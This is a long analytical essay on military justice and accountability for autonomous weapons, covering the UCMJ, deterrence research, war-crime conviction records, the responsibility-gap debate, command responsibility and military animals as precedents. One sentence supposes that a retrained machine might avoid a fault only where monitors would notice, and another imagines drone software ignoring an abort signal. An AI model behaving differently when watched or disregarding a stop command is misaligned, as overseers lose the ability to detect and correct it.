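A soldier who ignores a superior's instructions may go to prison, while a civilian who ignores his manager's may lose his job but normally commits no crime. In the United States, Congress put such military offenses, along with ordinary crimes such as murder, in the Uniform Code of Military Justice (UCMJ), part of Title 10 of the U.S. Code. Article 92 makes it a crime to disobey a lawful order or to be derelict in one's duties. Under Article 94, soldiers who act together to refuse orders, intending to override lawful military authority, are guilty of mutiny. A court-martial can sentence them to death, along with any soldier who sees the mutiny and fails to do his utmost to stop it. A sentry who sleeps at his post in wartime can also be sentenced to death under Article 95, and a sentry commits an offense even by sitting down when he isn't allowed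 to.

Commanders deal with much misconduct themselves. Article 15 lets them impose penalties such as extra duty or a demotion without a trial or a criminal record. Under the U.S. Code's *Commanding officer's non-judicial punishment* (2010), the soldier can demand a court-martial instead, unless he is serving on a ship. Courts-martial are military criminal courts in which a panel of service members can take the place of a civilian jury. Commanders used to decide which cases went to trial, but since the end of 2023 independent military prosecutors have made that decision for murder and some other grave crimes.

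According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Manual for Courts-Martial* (2023), the purposes of military law are to promote justice, to help maintain discipline, and to make the armed forces more effective. A court-martial therefore has to consider an offense's effect on the unit's mission as well as on the victim.

### What punishment is for

Under Article 56 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, a court-martial's sentence should deter misconduct, protect others from the offender, reform him and promote respect for the law. The court must also consider the harm to victims. Some of these purposes have a counterpart for machines.

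Imprisoning a soldier or taking an autonomous gun out of service prevents either from shooting anyone else at a checkpoint. Removal may even work better on machines, because engineers who find a fault in one gun can withdraw every gun that runs the same software before the others make the same mistake. But an army that jails one of its 400 gunners loses only one, whereas an army that withdraws 400 guns with faulty software may leave 400 posts unguarded. Its commanders will therefore be tempted to keep using the software.

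Reforming a soldier also has a counterpart in machines. Article 56 mentions "retraining and return to duty", and engineers can retrain a program and test it again. Nagin, in *Deterrence*, a review of research on civilian crime, reports that imprisonment has no effect on later offending, or slightly increases it, compared with punishments outside prison. Retraining a machine can also fail, if the machine learns to avoid the fault only where monitors would notice it.

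Redress for victims differs less between soldiers and machines than critics sometimes suggest. The philosopher Peter Asaro said in the Future of Life Institute's *Who is Responsible for Autonomous Weapons?* that the US military could sue the supplier of a bad weapon, but that a person whom the weapon wrongly targeted would have "no real legal recourse". He also said that there isn't really liability in war. When a soldier shoots a father at a checkpoint, the family can seldom sue anyone either. American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan made condolence payments to some families without admitting fault, and a government could pay the same amount when a machine fires. A trial can also give a family a public account of what happened. A machine's log could supply some of the facts, but no gunner would have to explain in court why he fired.

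Public condemnation is harder to apply to machines. When a court convicts a soldier, it tells him, the victims and the rest of the army that he did wrong. An army could scrap an autonomous weapon in front of the victims and other soldiers, but the weapon would not understand that it was being condemned.

People nevertheless want to punish machines. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, Lima, Cha and colleagues (2020) gave 3,315 Americans short descriptions of an AI program, a robot or a human causing harm in medicine or war. Participants rated how much punishment each deserved on a scale from 0 to 3, giving the machines an average of 1.42 and the humans 2.41. Yet participants thought the machines were barely aware of what they had done. On average, they also doubted that punishment would deter a machine or give it what it deserved, though they thought a machine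 could learn from its wrongdoing. The philosopher John Danaher uses the term "retribution gap" for the mismatch between people's desire for retribution and the lack of anyone who deserves it.

Participants may have punished the machines partly to teach other people a lesson, which Lima and colleagues suggest as a question for later research. The descriptions left out most of what a court would consider, and a significant number of participants gave the machines no punishment. But participants also held the people and organizations around the machine responsible, including its supervisor and manufacturer. If a court could find one of those people guilty, it could condemn them without pretending that a weapon can understand condemnation.

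The threat of punishment cannot deter a finished autonomous weapon. Critics can therefore argue that we trust soldiers at checkpoints partly because a soldier who murders a driver expects to go to prison. This argument is weaker if soldiers don't expect to be punished.

### How often courts punish war crimes

Reporters for the podcast *In the Dark* spent four years suing the US military for records of possible war crimes in Iraq and Afghanistan. According to the Pulitzer Center's *The War Crimes That the Military Buried* (2024), they found 781 cases that the military had investigated, with more than 1,800 alleged victims. They left out drone strikes, which the military doesn't usually treat as crimes.

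| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Cases the military investigated | 781 |
| Cases in which investigators found a probable crime, a breach of the rules of engagement or unjustified force | 151 |
| Alleged perpetrators in those 151 cases | 572 |
| Alleged perpetrators whom courts convicted | 130 |
| Alleged perpetrators sentenced to confinement | Fewer than one in five |
| Median sentence | Eight months |

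Courts convicted only 23 percent of the alleged perpetrators, even after investigators had concluded that something was wrong. Fewer than one in ten were sentenced to more than eight months. Commanders dealt with many of the others through extra duty, demotions or reprimands.

One of the cases was the killing of 24 Iraqi civilians at Haditha in November 2005. The military charged four Marines with murder but dropped the charges against three. The squad leader, Sergeant Frank Wuterich, pleaded guilty to negligent dereliction of duty, and the judge reduced his rank, a sentence his lawyer called "essentially a parking ticket".

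Some of the dismissed cases closely resemble the night checkpoint. Soldiers shot civilians who had approached checkpoints too fast or while distracted, and investigators judged the killings to be acceptable escalations of force. Some of those judgments may have been right, since the law tolerates honest mistakes. But a soldier who knew of these decisions would have had little reason to think he would go to prison for mistaking a harmless car for a threat.

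A Pentagon task force collected files on 320 atrocities in Vietnam that the US Army had substantiated, and the Los Angeles Times reviewed them decades later. Investigators had enough evidence to charge 203 soldiers, but the Army court-martialed 57 and convicted 23, as CBS News' *New Light On Vietnam War Secrets* reports. In more than half of the substantiated cases, the soldiers' superiors took no action, according to a copy of the newspaper's article on the History News Network. The longest sentence was 20 years, and the soldier who received it served seven months.

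These files do not cover every prosecution of the war. They omit the My Lai massacre, and The Washington Post's *Few Troops Tried For Killing Civilians* quotes a much higher count by a scholar named Solis, who found that courts convicted 95 soldiers and 27 Marines of murder or manslaughter in Vietnam. Troops who killed civilians could therefore be punished, though the chance was probably small.

Neither set of records can show how many crimes the threat of punishment prevented, because crimes that soldiers decided not to commit were never recorded. The Iraq and Afghanistan database also contains some allegations that were probably false. The critics' argument depends mainly on how people respond to a penalty that is severe but unlikely.

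### Certainty and severity

Criminologists have studied this question among civilians. Nagin concludes that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. According to the National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence*, even draconian punishment deters criminals poorly if they see only a slim chance of being caught. In a randomized trial, people who owed court-ordered fines were much more likely to pay when they faced an imminent threat of even a short time in jail. By contrast, young people in Florida did not commit measurably fewer crimes when they turned 18 and came under the much harsher adult courts. California's "three strikes" law threatened people who had two serious convictions with at least 25 years in prison for a third, and reduced arrests among them by about 20 percent.

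Punishment for a war crime depends on several steps, any of which can fail. Suppose investigators hear of half of all war crimes and find enough evidence in half of those. If courts then convict 23 percent of the perpetrators, as in the database, a soldier who commits a war crime has about a 6 percent chance of conviction. The first two figures are guesses, but the chance of conviction would stay low for most plausible values.

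Soldiers are much more likely to be caught for everyday military offenses than for murdering civilians. A sergeant who walks the line every hour will soon find a sleeping sentry, and his visits probably do more to keep the sentry awake than the death penalty in Article 95. So fear of punishment may be a fairly good explanation for why soldiers stay at their posts, but a rather poor one for why most of them don't murder civilians.

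The research may not apply fully to soldiers, who live under much closer supervision than civilians and may fear the enemy more than any court. Nagin also points out that people who are arrested can lose the respect of friends and family whatever the sentence. In a platoon, fear of losing comrades' respect may deter a soldier from shooting a child, but it may also deter him from reporting a comrade who does.

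Discipline can also help a criminal order succeed. In February 1968, according to CBS News, a lieutenant in Vietnam told his men to "kill anything that moves", and members of the company rounded up and shot villagers, including women and children. Article 92 requires soldiers to obey only lawful orders, so a soldier who refused this one would have had a good defense. But he would have had to refuse in front of the lieutenant, who could punish him or give him the most dangerous job on the next patrol. If he obeyed, a court might convict him years later, but probably wouldn't. Because people respond more to the likelihood of a penalty than to its severity, fear would have pushed him toward shooting.

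### Whether a machine needs deterring

Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that machines don't need deterring because they have no fear, desire for revenge or self-interest. The Haditha killings, which support their case, began after a roadside bomb killed a popular lance corporal in Wuterich's squad. A machine would not have grieved for him or wanted revenge. It also would have had no motive for another crime in the database, in which soldiers raped a fourteen-year-old girl and murdered her and her family.

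This is a strong reply for crimes that soldiers commit against their orders, but it does not cover mistakes. Suppose that out of 100 wrongful killings by soldiers, 30 come from anger or cruelty and 70 from error. Machines that made as many errors as the soldiers would prevent 30 deaths. If they made 43 percent more errors, they would kill about 100 people and the advantage would disappear. Nobody knows the true proportions, and they probably differ greatly between checkpoints and house searches.

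A machine's lack of anger is also little help if the person directing it is angry. A squad leader who has just lost a friend could send an armed drone down the street where the bomb went off and set it to attack every man it finds. Punishment might deter him, so an army that uses machines still needs military justice for the people who control them.

Critics can add that punishing a soldier also puts pressure on everyone who trained, ordered or supervised him. A gunner on trial for shooting a family has good reason to tell the court that his lieutenant put up no warning lights, or that his captain told him to fire first. If a machine fired instead, its log may contain the same facts, but there is no defendant with a reason to point them out. If the inquiry finds that the software mistook a family car for a threat, everyone involved can agree that the weapon malfunctioned, and the lieutenant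 may never have to explain the missing lights.

In the Future of Life Institute's account, Asaro warns that states could blame their systems for malfunctioning instead of taking responsibility for their decisions. He also thinks that commanders feel less responsible for a weapon as it becomes more sophisticated and harder to predict. He would require commanders to demonstrate that they can fully control a system before they use it in war. He offers no measurements of how commanders feel, but the incentive he describes is easy to see, since blaming a malfunction protects the careers of everyone in the chain of command.

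Existing military discipline sets a low standard for comparison. The Pulitzer Center reports that commanders in Iraq and Afghanistan almost never seemed to face consequences for their subordinates' misdeeds, even though these human subordinates could testify against them. Replacing soldiers with machines would therefore weaken a pressure on commanders that the law provides for but armies have rarely applied.

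Armies could increase the pressure on officers. Dereliction of duty already covers an officer who culpably neglects his work, and a general could also forbid anyone to activate a gun without a current test certificate, outside its approved area, or for longer than its approved time. The gun's log would record each breach, so officers would face a high chance of detection, which seems to deter people best. A modest penalty such as a lost promotion might then be enough. This would work only if someone outside the officer's chain of command read the logs and could start a case. It would also miss many of the people who shaped the gun's behavior, because the UCMJ does not normally cover civilian engineers working for a contractor at home.

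## Who answers for the acts of a delegate

An army can punish careless officers, but some deaths will occur without any officer having been careless. Suppose a battalion is hunting armored vehicles at night on a road where scouts have seen no civilian traffic for a week. An ambulance turns onto the road from an unmapped farm track. Its driver has covered the roof with a tarpaulin to keep out the rain, hiding the red cross. A drone strikes the ambulance and kills the driver, a nurse and two patients.

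Suppose a sergeant flying a drone mistakes an ambulance for an armored troop carrier on his thermal screen and fires. Now suppose instead that a major commanding a battalion launches an autonomous drone to search a road for an hour, and its software makes the same mistake. The drone had passed its legal review and never confused the two vehicles in testing. Critics of the delegation argument object that a machine, unlike a soldier, cannot answer for a wrongful killing.

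### Cause, blame, crime and compensation

"Responsible" has several meanings here. Many people helped to cause the deaths, including the major, the programmers and even the driver who tied on the tarpaulin, but a person can cause harm without being at fault. Moral blame requires that someone acted wrongly and could have acted otherwise. Criminal liability is narrower, since a court has to find a prohibited act and a guilty state of mind. For war crimes, that state of mind is usually intent and knowledge, although recklessness is sometimes enough. A state may owe compensation even if no individual is guilty.

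An accountability gap is a case in which a person or machine does serious wrongful harm and it would be unfair to hold any person responsible. A case can have a gap in one sense of responsibility and not in another. For example, the government may compensate the victims' families without anyone taking the blame.

### Sparrow's argument

The best-known argument from the accountability gap concerns moral blame. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asks who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon did something that we would normally call a war crime. His argument runs as follows:

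1. An army can fight justly only if it is possible to hold someone justly responsible for the deaths that occur in the war.
2. The more autonomous a weapon is, the less fair it is to blame its designers and programmers for what it does.
3. The same is true of the officer who ordered its use. An army could insist on blaming him anyway, but he would then sometimes be "entirely responsible" for actions he had no control over.
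4. Nobody can punish a machine, so the machine cannot be responsible either.
5. Therefore it is unethical to use such weapons in war.

In *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, Danaher (2017) calls Sparrow's argument the classic statement of the problem. Sparrow had in mind sophisticated machines with internal states resembling beliefs and values. The drone in the ambulance case only matches images, so premise 2 is less convincing for it. Its programmers determined how it classifies vehicles, although they did not foresee every result.

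Premise 1 also has a problem, because it seems to rule out using human soldiers too. If the sergeant made an honest and reasonable mistake, nobody is to blame for his strike, yet few people would conclude that armies should not use sergeants. Sparrow could reply that the sergeant is at least answerable, because he made the decision and an inquiry can ask him why, even if it then excuses him. In the autonomous version, the major can explain why he launched the drone, but nobody can explain a decision to fire on that particular vehicle, because nobody made one. This difference is real but smaller than the one Sparrow claims.

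### Responsibility along the chain of command

Schulzke (2013), in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, reaches the opposite conclusion from Sparrow. Armies already divide responsibility among decision makers at different levels and limit how freely each may act. Schulzke argues that if an autonomous weapon operates inside this hierarchy, its creators and its civilian and military superiors can be responsible for what it does.

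The philosopher Kevin Schieman gives a similar reply in *The Soldier's Share* (2023). He argues that Sparrow assumes that when an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for its actions. By that standard, no soldier has ever acted autonomously, because soldiers kill for the ends of a political community and share responsibility with those who direct them.

Schieman's main example is Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq who, with others from his platoon, raped and murdered a fourteen-year-old girl and killed her family. The army had enlisted Green on a "moral waiver" despite his criminal record. During a mental health screening he said four times that he wanted to kill Iraqis, and he told his battalion commander the same thing. His superiors kept him on duty. Green was guilty, but Schieman argues that his superiors were also to blame, because they had overwhelming evidence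 that he could not be trusted to kill only lawful targets. A commander who deploys a machine knowing that it cannot tell lawful targets from unlawful ones is to blame for similar reasons.

The example works because there were so many warnings. There were none in the ambulance case, so the example does not show that the major is to blame. Schieman accepts that new technology will require more foresight and competence from commanders. He is more scared that many people might come to share the blame for machines' wrongful killings than that nobody could be blamed for them.

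Militaries also hold officers to account without accusing them of a crime. The US Navy may relieve a captain of command if her ship collides with another vessel through negligence while she is asleep. Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), uses this example to extend to machines the military principle that a commander cannot delegate responsibility. On this view, any accountability gap comes from an institution's choice, not from the technology itself. But Filler adds that the navy does not punish leaders for every failure, and removes them when they have failed to build a crew that acts responsibly without constant supervision. If the major prepared his battalion well, he would not be at fault by this standard either.

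A stricter rule would have the major accept responsibility in advance for whatever the drone does. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that an officer agree to answer for a machine's unpredictable acts in return for the prestige of a post. Such consent answers part of Sparrow's complaint about fairness. It could justify taking away the major's command, because he would have known the terms. But it may not justify moral blame, since agreeing to take the blame for something doesn't make a person guilty of it.

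All these replies also depend on armies enforcing the responsibility they assign. *A Moral Bind?*, an article on autonomous weapons and institutions, argues that commanders' incentives undermine proposals to assign responsibility along the chain of command. Officers who may one day launch such drones have a reason to be lenient with the major. They may also sincerely see the drone as the one that acted. In one study, staff at the Dutch defense ministry attributed more agency to an autonomous weapon than to a human-operated drone.

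### Superior responsibility

A commander can be guilty of a war crime that he neither committed nor ordered. Under the doctrine of superior responsibility, a court can convict him if three conditions hold:

- The people who committed the crime were his subordinates.
- He knew, or had reason to know, that they were committing it or were about to.
- He failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish it.

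The wording of command responsibility varies between treaties. The statute of the International Criminal Court can hold military commanders responsible if they "should have known" of their subordinates' crimes, but civilian superiors only if they knew or consciously disregarded clear information.

Some lawyers would apply the doctrine of command responsibility to machines. Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias argue that a commander's relationship with an autonomous weapon resembles his relationship with soldiers, since he can direct, limit and withdraw it. Spadaro (2023) rejects this argument in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*.

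Command responsibility is hard to apply to machines partly because the doctrine concerns control over people. The judges who tried the Congolese militia leader Jean-Pierre Bemba, who was later acquitted on appeal, listed signs of "effective control", including the power to promote and discipline subordinates and to open investigations. Many of these signs make sense only for people. A commander can withdraw a drone or confine it to an area, but he can do the same with a howitzer, which no one considers a subordinate.

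Spadaro also argues that a superior's guilt must derive from a crime committed by his subordinates, and that a machine cannot form the intent that a crime requires. Buchan and Tsagourias reply that the outward act is enough. They compare the machine to a soldier with an excuse, such as diminished mental capacity, whose superior may still be guilty of failing to prevent the act. Spadaro answers that such excuses are exceptional among people, whereas a machine can never have a guilty mind.

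Finally, a superior must punish crimes or refer them to the authorities, and he cannot punish a drone or refer it to them. Spadaro concludes that he lacks effective control over it in the legal sense. This is the weakest of the three arguments, because the court in the Bemba case defined effective control as the ability to prevent crimes, repress them "or" refer them, and a major who can recall a drone has some ability to prevent them.

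The other two arguments are enough to keep the doctrine from applying to machines as it stands. Spadaro would not rewrite it, because that could make whoever was nominally in control guilty even if they were not at fault. She quotes Crootof, who thinks it unjust to convict commanders for acts they can neither predict nor punish. Jenks and Roff (2022), however, argue in *AI Enabled Weapons* that the theory of command responsibility will need to shift.

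Command responsibility still applies to the machine's operator and his superior. If an operator launches a drone to hit ambulances, he commits a war crime, and his superior may be guilty of failing to stop him. But if the drone's autonomy means the operator has no guilty mind, his superior escapes liability too.

### Command responsibility as a model for control

In *Command Responsibility* (2021), Miller, a US Army lawyer, uses the doctrine to decide how armies should design and use autonomous weapons. Diplomats often call for "meaningful human control" without agreeing on what it means. Miller defines it as the control that a commander needs to exercise responsible command. Under this definition, commanders don't have to approve every attack, but designers must enable them to understand the weapon's abilities and limits, explain these to their troops, restrict at least where and when the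 weapon operates, and investigate why it did something unexpected.

Miller imagines a weapon that targets tanks and misidentifies civilian vehicles slightly more often than a person would. A commander could confine it to stretches of road far from any town, use it when traffic is light and put up roadblocks. She could save her human-piloted helicopters for the towns. If the weapon needed supervision to be lawful, she would also have to be able to set it to stop attacking whenever jamming cut the link.

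Even a commander who did all this might face an unforeseeable error. Miller denies that this is a loophole peculiar to autonomous weapons and compares it to a satellite-guided bomb that goes astray because of a guidance fault. The commander is not liable for the first such accident, but she must investigate it or report it to someone who can. If she does neither and keeps using the weapon where it may fail again, she could be criminally liable. If investigators cannot find out why the software failed, she must severely restrict the weapon's use or stop using it.

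Spadaro agrees that a first malfunction puts everyone on notice, and that a superior may then have to stop using the weapon until engineers have adjusted it. But notice might not be enough for a conviction. The International Criminal Court's appeals judges have read the usual knowledge requirement as virtual certainty that the harm will occur. A major who knew that his drone struck a protected vehicle on one flight in 500 would be taking a serious risk, but he could not be virtually certain of a strike on the next flight. A court that requires only recklessness could convict him more easily.

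Miller's claim that an error can be unforeseeable only once also depends on what counts as the same error. Suppose engineers retrain the drone to recognize ambulances under tarpaulins, and a month later it strikes one covered in snow. If the drone had 40 such defects, and each killed four people before anyone discovered it, 160 people would die even though no commander had ignored a specific warning. After enough different failures, though, a commander would have reason to expect more. Heller argues that an operator could hardly plead ignorance if he kept using a weapon that he knew had acted unpredictably before.

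### Honest mistakes by soldiers and machines

In a 2023 article, Heller accepts that autonomous weapons will sometimes leave nobody criminally responsible, but denies that this is a reason to ban them. He argues that this gap in responsibility would count against machines only if it were larger than the one that already exists with soldiers. His example is a soldier who attacks a Red Cross ambulance because he genuinely believes it is a tank. The soldier has committed no war crime, and neither has a drone operator who kills mourners at a funeral because he genuinely takes them for fighters.

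Critics also point to the "many hands" behind an autonomous weapon, any of whom can blame someone else. Heller replies that many hands may make it easier to find a guilty person, because only one of them needs to be guilty. Suppose a weapon kills a group of policemen because it confuses their uniforms with military ones. The officer who activated it may not have known it could make this mistake, but if the programmer knew, a court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting.

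Bo, in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), agrees that an accountability gap already exists but objects to treating it as inevitable. The law on attacks mainly punishes intended harm, and governments have little will to pursue unintended harm. Many people are also involved in a strike, so the analyst can blame the commander's demands, the commander can blame the intelligence, and everyone can call the result a mistake.

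Bo also thinks it is increasingly difficult to separate human errors from machine errors. If software had labeled the ambulance "troop carrier" on the sergeant's screen, and he had fired because of the label, the case would fit neither version. Bo warns that courts might then blame the wrong person. In some aviation accidents, people blamed the pilots although automated systems had taken over much of the control. She proposes rethinking criminal responsibility for war crimes, and she expects courts to focus more on known risks and failures to supervise. She writes that nobody has yet been prosecuted for a war crime committed with such systems.

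Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, replies that some armies will directly replace soldiers with machines, and gives Ukraine as an example. He defends comparing humans with machines and puts the burden of proof on the state that wants to use the weapon, but he does not return to the accountability gap.

Heller is right about the ambulance case, since an honest mistake by the sergeant leaves as little criminal liability as the drone's error. Whether machines widen the gap overall depends on how one measures it. Suppose soldiers wrongly strike 20 ambulances, 12 by honest mistake and 8 through recklessness or malice. Machines replacing them strike 10, 9 because of faults that nobody foresaw and 1 because an officer launched the drone recklessly. The number of strikes for which nobody is guilty falls from 12 to 9, but their share rises from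 60 to 90 percent. Someone who mainly wants fewer victims should prefer the machines. The higher share still matters if officers learn from it that investigations of machine strikes rarely end in blame.

### The ambulance case under existing law

| Who might answer | If the sergeant fires | If the software selects the ambulance |
|---|---|---|
| The delegate | No war crime, because his mistake was honest; an inquiry can question him | Cannot commit a crime; investigators have the log |
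| The major, for his own acts | No war crime, because he neither intended nor expected the strike | The same, but the inquiry depends much more on his choice of weapon, road and hour |
| The major, as a superior | Not liable, because no subordinate committed a crime | Not liable, because there is neither a crime nor a subordinate |
| The developer | Rarely an issue, because the camera and missile worked | Not guilty if the defect was unknown; possibly guilty if engineers knew of it and kept quiet |
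| The state | Owes reparation if it breached the law, for example by failing to take feasible precautions | The same, but its review and testing of the software also come into question |
| The victims' families | May get a payment and the sergeant's account | May get a payment and an account of the launch, but not of a decision to fire at the ambulance |

The developer's position changes most, because in the autonomous case its engineers shaped the classification that killed four people, whereas in the sergeant's case the manufacturer supplied working equipment. Convicting an engineer would still be difficult. Spadaro notes that prosecutors would have to show that the law of war applied to the engineer's conduct, that the conduct was connected to the armed conflict, and that it caused the crime. The engineer may have finished the work years before the war began.

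The commander's legal position hardly changes, but he loses a subordinate who shared responsibility with him and whom investigators could have questioned.

Existing law offers the families little in either version. Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) describes a right to remedy that includes reparations and a hearing before an independent body. But a state that took every feasible precaution may have broken no rule, in which case it owes them nothing.

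### State liability without fault

Crootof proposes a remedy that doesn't depend on finding a guilty person. In *War Torts* (2016), she argues that states should be liable for serious violations of the law of war by their autonomous weapons, even if nobody intended them. (A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can claim compensation.) In a 2022 article with the same title, she argues that the law of armed conflict has a "built-in accountability gap" (quoted in Bo), so states should pay for civilian harm in armed conflict whether or not the act that caused it was lawful.

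Under the broader version, the families would receive compensation after either strike. They would have to show that the state's forces caused the deaths, but not that the major was careless or the software defective. This is fair to the major, who did nothing wrong, and it puts the cost on the party that chose the weapon and benefits from its use. But states would have to agree to it, and those that fight most often would expect to pay the most.

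A rule that made the state pay compensation only for deaths caused by machines could also give it a financial reason to use soldiers, even when they would kill more civilians. Suppose that in the same missions soldiers would kill ten civilians and machines six, and that the state must pay $100,000 for each death a machine causes. The state would owe $600,000 if it used machines and nothing if it used soldiers. If the rule covered soldiers too, it would owe $1 million for using them.

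Payment alone would not satisfy Sparrow, because he wants someone who can justly bear responsibility for the deaths, and a treasury can pay without anyone admitting fault. It also might not make commanders more careful, since the major might never notice the cost if the money came from the general budget. A government could charge the payments to the service that launched the drone and require a public finding on each strike. This would give the generals a reason to ask why their software had mistaken an ambulance for a troop carrier.

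## Military working animals as a precedent

Armies have used dogs against people since ancient times, although a dog, like a drone, cannot answer for a wrongful killing. Animals are a useful test of the delegation argument because they perceive their surroundings, choose between actions and can do serious harm, yet they cannot understand the law and no court would now try one. Courts did try animals in the past, and in one case a dog went to prison for a year. Crootof cites a count of more than two hundred well-recorded animal trials in Western Europe between the ninth and nineteenth centuries.

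If armies control animals adequately, a commander can control a delegate that has no conscience and no fear of a court-martial. Critics who say machines would need these traits would have to explain why dogs do not need them.

### What armies have asked animals to do

| Animal | Task | Used in war? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol dogs | Chase, bite and hold a person on command | Yes, and still in service | Routine use, with a handler close by |
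| Soviet anti-tank dogs, 1941–43 | Carry a mine under a tank | Yes | Some damaged German tanks and some killed Soviet soldiers; the totals are poorly sourced |
| American bat bomb, 1942–44 | Carry small firebombs into buildings | No, only tested | Escaped bats burned a test airfield; the Navy canceled the project |
| Skinner's pigeons, 1943–44 | Steer a bomb by pecking at an image of the target | No, only tested | Worked in demonstrations; the government dropped the project |
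| US Navy dolphins, since about 1960 | Find mines and swimmers | Yes, for searching and guarding | Useful for finding things; stories that they killed swimmers are poorly sourced |

The Soviet dogs came closest to being autonomous weapons. In the 1930s, trainers tried to teach dogs to carry a bomb to a target, release it by pulling a strap with their teeth, and run back. After six months, no dog had mastered this, so the trainers simplified the task. They kept the dogs hungry, put food under tanks, and fitted each dog with a mine that exploded when a lever on its back struck the underside of a tank.

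By one detailed account, the first 30 dogs reached the front in late summer 1941. Four blew up near German tanks. Six ran back from the gunfire and exploded in the Soviet trenches, and German troops shot three more. The army had trained the dogs on parked tanks that did not fire, to save fuel and ammunition, and in battle the dogs refused to go under moving ones. Soviet sources later claimed that dogs had damaged about 300 tanks, a figure that many Russian historians consider propaganda.

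Crootof tells a better-known story about these dogs, in which the Soviets trained them on their own diesel tanks, so in battle the dogs ignored the gasoline-burning German tanks and ran to the Soviet ones, which smelled familiar. On the podcast Tech Refactored, she concluded that trained systems will perform according to their training, and that we can't expect them to know its purpose. The lesson is good, but the story is doubtful, because her article relies on an encyclopedia of weapons for it and most Soviet tanks of the 1930s also burned gasoline. The dogs' training on parked tanks illustrates the lesson just as well, since it taught them that tanks are silent and still, which nobody intended. A classifier could likewise learn, without anyone intending it, that dust is a sign of threat.

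The six dogs that ran back also show that breaking off an attack can be dangerous. Their handlers had already pulled the safety pins, and the mines had no mechanism for disarming them. Directive 3000.09 may require a drone to break off an attack, and if the drone is to fly home with a live warhead, it needs a reliable way to make the warhead safe first.

The bat bomb's designers gave up almost all control. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Bat Bombers* (1990), Lytle Adams, a dental surgeon, had just visited the caves at Carlsbad, New Mexico, when he heard about the attack on Pearl Harbor. He proposed dropping bats with timed firebombs over Japanese cities, where they would roost in the eaves and attics of wooden houses. According to American Heritage, early experiments suggested that bats could carry very little, but later tests showed that they could carry 15 to 18 grams, and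 the Army Air Force asked to proceed. Each casing was to hold 1,040 bats.

Nobody could guide or recall the bats after release. In May 1943, armed bats escaped during a test and set fire to an airfield near Carlsbad. The Navy took over the project that August, and Admiral Ernest King canceled it in 1944 because he heard that it would probably not be ready until mid-1945. There is no sign that the lack of control, or the danger to families in the houses where the bats would roost, contributed to the decision.

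The psychologist B. F. Skinner gave his pigeons a much narrower task. A lens in the nose of a gliding bomb would project the view ahead onto a screen, and a pigeon trained with grain to peck at the target would peck at its image. Off-center pecks would steer the bomb until the target was centered again. The scheme, which Air Force Magazine (1992) lists among the war's "bizarre weapons projects", was more conservative than the bat bomb because a person would have chosen the target and the pigeon would only have kept the bomb on course. Under the Pentagon's current definitions, that would make the weapon semi-autonomous.

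The US Navy used dolphins to guard a harbor in Vietnam against enemy swimmers and, in 2003, to help search for mines near the Iraqi port of Umm Qasr. Stories that dolphins killed swimmers in Vietnam rest on claims by a few people, and the Navy denies ever having trained marine mammals to injure anyone. Its public explanation is that a dolphin can't tell a friendly swimmer from an enemy, so it would be unwise to let the dolphin decide. The dolphins find and mark every swimmer, and people decide what to do about each one.

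### How a handler controls a patrol dog

Patrol dogs are the best precedent for defenders of autonomous weapons, because armies routinely use the dogs against people. The Department of the Air Force's *Military Working Dog Program* (2022) classes releasing a dog to bite as less-lethal force, which a handler may use only as a last resort. The Department of the Army's *Army Regulation 190-12* (1993) described releasing a dog on someone suspected of a serious offense as the minimum force necessary when the alternative was letting the suspect escape or using deadly force.

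Under the Air Force rules, the handler must first make sure the dog has identified the person he wants it to bite. If there is time, he shouts, "Halt or I will release my dog", and abroad he also shouts it in the local language. He may not release the dog at someone in a crowd. If children are present, he may release it only as a last resort short of deadly force. He may not send it after someone he can't see, except to search an unoccupied building.

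After releasing the dog, the handler follows as closely as he can and calls it off if the person stops, surrenders or disappears from view. If the dog bites, he takes hold of it before ordering "OUT", the command to let go. If it ignores the command, he removes it by hand.

These rules depend on work that begins long before the chase.

| Control | On a patrol dog | Nearest control on a machine |
|---|---|---|
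| Selection | The kennel weeds out dogs that flee from gunfire or attack the person firing | The army rejects designs that fail in trials |
| Conditioning | Trainers repeat commands, rewards and corrections until obedience is a habit | Engineers train the software on examples or a score |
| Certification | Examiners test the dog and its handler together at least once a year | Testers check the weapon, and officials review it again after substantial changes |
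| Leash | The handler physically holds the dog back | Engineers build in limits on area and time, or a lock on the trigger |
| Recall | The handler shouts "OUT" | The operator sends an abort signal, if the link works |
| Withdrawal | The commander forbids anyone to release the dog | The commander grounds the weapon or restricts it to surveillance |

The rules for certifying military dogs and withdrawing them from use carry over well to machines. In one exercise, the handler sends the dog after a person playing an intruder, then shouts "OUT" during the chase. The dog must stop and must not bite, whatever the intruder does. If it fails this or any other critical test of controlled aggression, the squadron commander must order in writing that nobody release it to use force until it has retrained and passed. It may still sniff for explosives in the meantime. An army could easily write the same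 rule for an armed robot that failed to stop on command, and still use the robot to carry a camera.

Recall carries over less well to machines because it depends on the speed of the weapon. A dog running at ten meters a second takes five seconds to reach someone 50 meters away, and the handler can call it back for most of that time. A rifle bullet covers the same distance in less than a tenth of a second, so the operator of an autonomous gun can prevent further shots but cannot recall one already fired. A drone that takes several seconds to dive is more like the dog, provided somebody is watching and jamming has not cut the link. But if the drone's software ignores the abort signal, the operator cannot physically pull it away as a handler could a dog.

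Even a well-trained dog isn't fully predictable. Handlers must warn people that it may bite "with or without command". Trainers teach it to attack again without an order if a suspect turns on the handler during a search. So armies accept some independent use of force by an animal, but with a person a few steps away.

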